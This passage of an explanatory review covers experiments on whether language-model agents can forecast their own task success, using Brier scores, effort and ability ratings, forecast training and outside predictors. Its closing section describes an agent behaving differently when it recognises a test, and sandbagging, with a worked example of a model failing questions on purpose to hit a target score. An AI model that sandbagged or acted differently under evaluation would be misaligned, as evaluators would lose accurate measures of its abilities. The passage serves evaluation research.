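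| Brier score after the task | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score for a constant forecast | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The constant forecast beats every self-forecast in the table. The comparison slightly favours the constant forecast because it uses success rates from the same 100 tasks, but an evaluator could get similar rates from earlier tasks of the same kind. A supervisor with a record of earlier tasks would do better to use the average than to ask any of these models about an individual task.

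All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the task than after seeing the finished code, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code distracts from the difficulty of the task. In one example, a model estimated a 45 per cent chance of success before the task because a required setting would be hard to identify. After seeing the code, it raised the estimate to 82 per cent, but the code failed.

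Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For Claude and Gemini, it lowered forecasts more on failed tasks than on successful ones, which may be a real improvement, although the differences were not statistically significant. For GPT, it lowered all forecasts by about the same amount. Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction, improved GPT's calibration far more, cutting the error from 0.42 to 0.01. But it keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't help a supervisor decide which tasks to trust the model with.

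Forecasts usually fell during the work, whether or not the task eventually succeeded. Claude's average forecast dropped from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. Barkan and colleagues found the opposite for earlier Claude models. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and the forecasts came from the working model in one and a separate copy in the other. Either way, a supervisor can't assume that rising confidence means the work is going well.

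A second opinion from another model may not help either. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT's average estimate of the chance of success was 74 per cent for its own code and 51 per cent for Gemini's. Gemini's estimates were 72 per cent for its own code and 91 per cent for GPT's. The Brier scores for the estimates of the other model's code were 0.37 and 0.55, about as poor as those for the models' estimates of their own. Before the main tasks, the three models' predictions of success or failure matched in 87 per cent of cases, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

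Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, so the exact gaps are out of date. Comparing a new model with a constant forecast is just as easy.

### Ratings of effort and ability

Competency reports may be inaccurate partly because models are asked only how confident they are. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks in eight areas, including programming, mathematics, science and understanding people. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other qualities such as the effort the question required and its own ability to answer it.

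For most models, ratings of effort or ability predicted mistakes better than ratings of confidence. Choosing the best rating for each model improved discrimination by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points on average. Effort worked best on tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence more often worked best on tasks that mainly required recalling facts. Ratings related to emotion, such as how pleasant the task was, added little.

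Averaged across the models, effort also had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution. The calibration error could change, however, if the researchers converted the effort ratings into stand-ins for probabilities in a different way. They had to convert the ratings because an effort rating of 3 out of 10 is not a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of success.

The models gave those ratings after answering. To test whether ratings help before a model answers, the researchers let models decline hard questions after considering their own confidence, effort or ability. The table shows the share of answered questions that the models got right.

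| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer every question | 28.2% | 38.2% | 52.4% |
| May decline | 32.2% | 44.4% | 52.5% |
| May decline, considers confidence | 35.2% | 45.7% | 52.8% |
| May decline, considers effort | 39.4% | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| May decline, considers all three | 41.5% | 53.4% | 53.2% |

Considering effort helped Claude more than considering confidence did, and considering all three helped both Claude and DeepSeek most. Gemini's results hardly changed because it seldom declined questions it would have got wrong, although its ratings contained useful information. A supervisor could set a cutoff on such ratings instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. The study used single questions, so it does not show whether effort ratings would predict the result of a long task with many steps.

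### Training an agent to forecast, and predicting from outside

Researchers can also train a model to forecast its results. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in three text-based environments. At each step the model chose an action and stated its confidence, *c*, that the whole run would succeed. Training rewarded it with:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

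Here *Y* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the reward is 1 minus the Brier score for that step. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is highest when *c* equals *p*.

Hathidara then compared the model's forecasts on recorded runs with an outside predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output. The table shows discrimination scores, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

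| Environment | Model before training | Model after training | Outside predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

Training helped in all three environments, but the outside predictor still did better in two of them. That predictor works largely because unsuccessful runs tend to last longer, so a run that has reached a late step is more likely to fail. This makes it useful for deciding when to stop a run, but not whether to start one. In a separate test on live ALFWorld runs, a predictor based only on the step number did no better than guessing during the first three steps.

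The live test also shows that a good calibration score can be misleading. Only 5.7 per cent of steps belonged to successful runs, so a constant forecast of 5.7 per cent would have a Brier score of 0.054. Before training, the model's average forecast was 47.5 per cent and its Brier score was 0.250. Training with different versions of the reward lowered the score to between 0.044 and 0.054, but most of this improvement came from learning that success was rare.

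The trained models showed a smaller, real gain early in the runs. In the first three steps, they scored between 0.137 and 0.157, better than the score of about 0.161 that a constant forecast would get. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49 per cent to between 56 and 66 per cent. In ALFWorld, the models became better at predicting which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. A supervisor deciding whether to assign a task mainly needs the first kind of prediction.

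Other outside predictors use more information. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes one that estimates an agent's chance of success from features of its entire run, such as how uncertain the model was in its early steps and how its confidence changed. It needs the entire run, so it suits a supervisor deciding whether to accept finished work. Ability profiles and time horizons can serve as outside predictors before a run, but none of these experiments compared their predictions with a model's own forecasts on the same tasks.

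### When the agent can recognise a test

All these tests assume that an agent behaves in testing as it will in use. A language model's behaviour may change when its instructions or surroundings look like a test. Its measured success rate and forecast accuracy would then apply only to situations that look like tests. A good Brier score would not rule this out, because the forecasts and outcomes would both come from those situations.

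A model might also deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence makes it harder to hit a target score. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions but expects to solve 90. To score 50, it attempts 50 of the questions it expects to solve and fails the rest on purpose. Since it can solve only about two-thirds of those 50, it scores about 33. For the models they tested, Barkan and colleagues think evaluators would probably notice such a large shortfall. A model with accurate forecasts could hit its target, so better self-assessment would make sandbagging harder to detect.

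Evaluators can rely less on tests by recording the agent's forecasts in ordinary use and comparing them with the results. They still need a way to determine those results independently of the agent's account.
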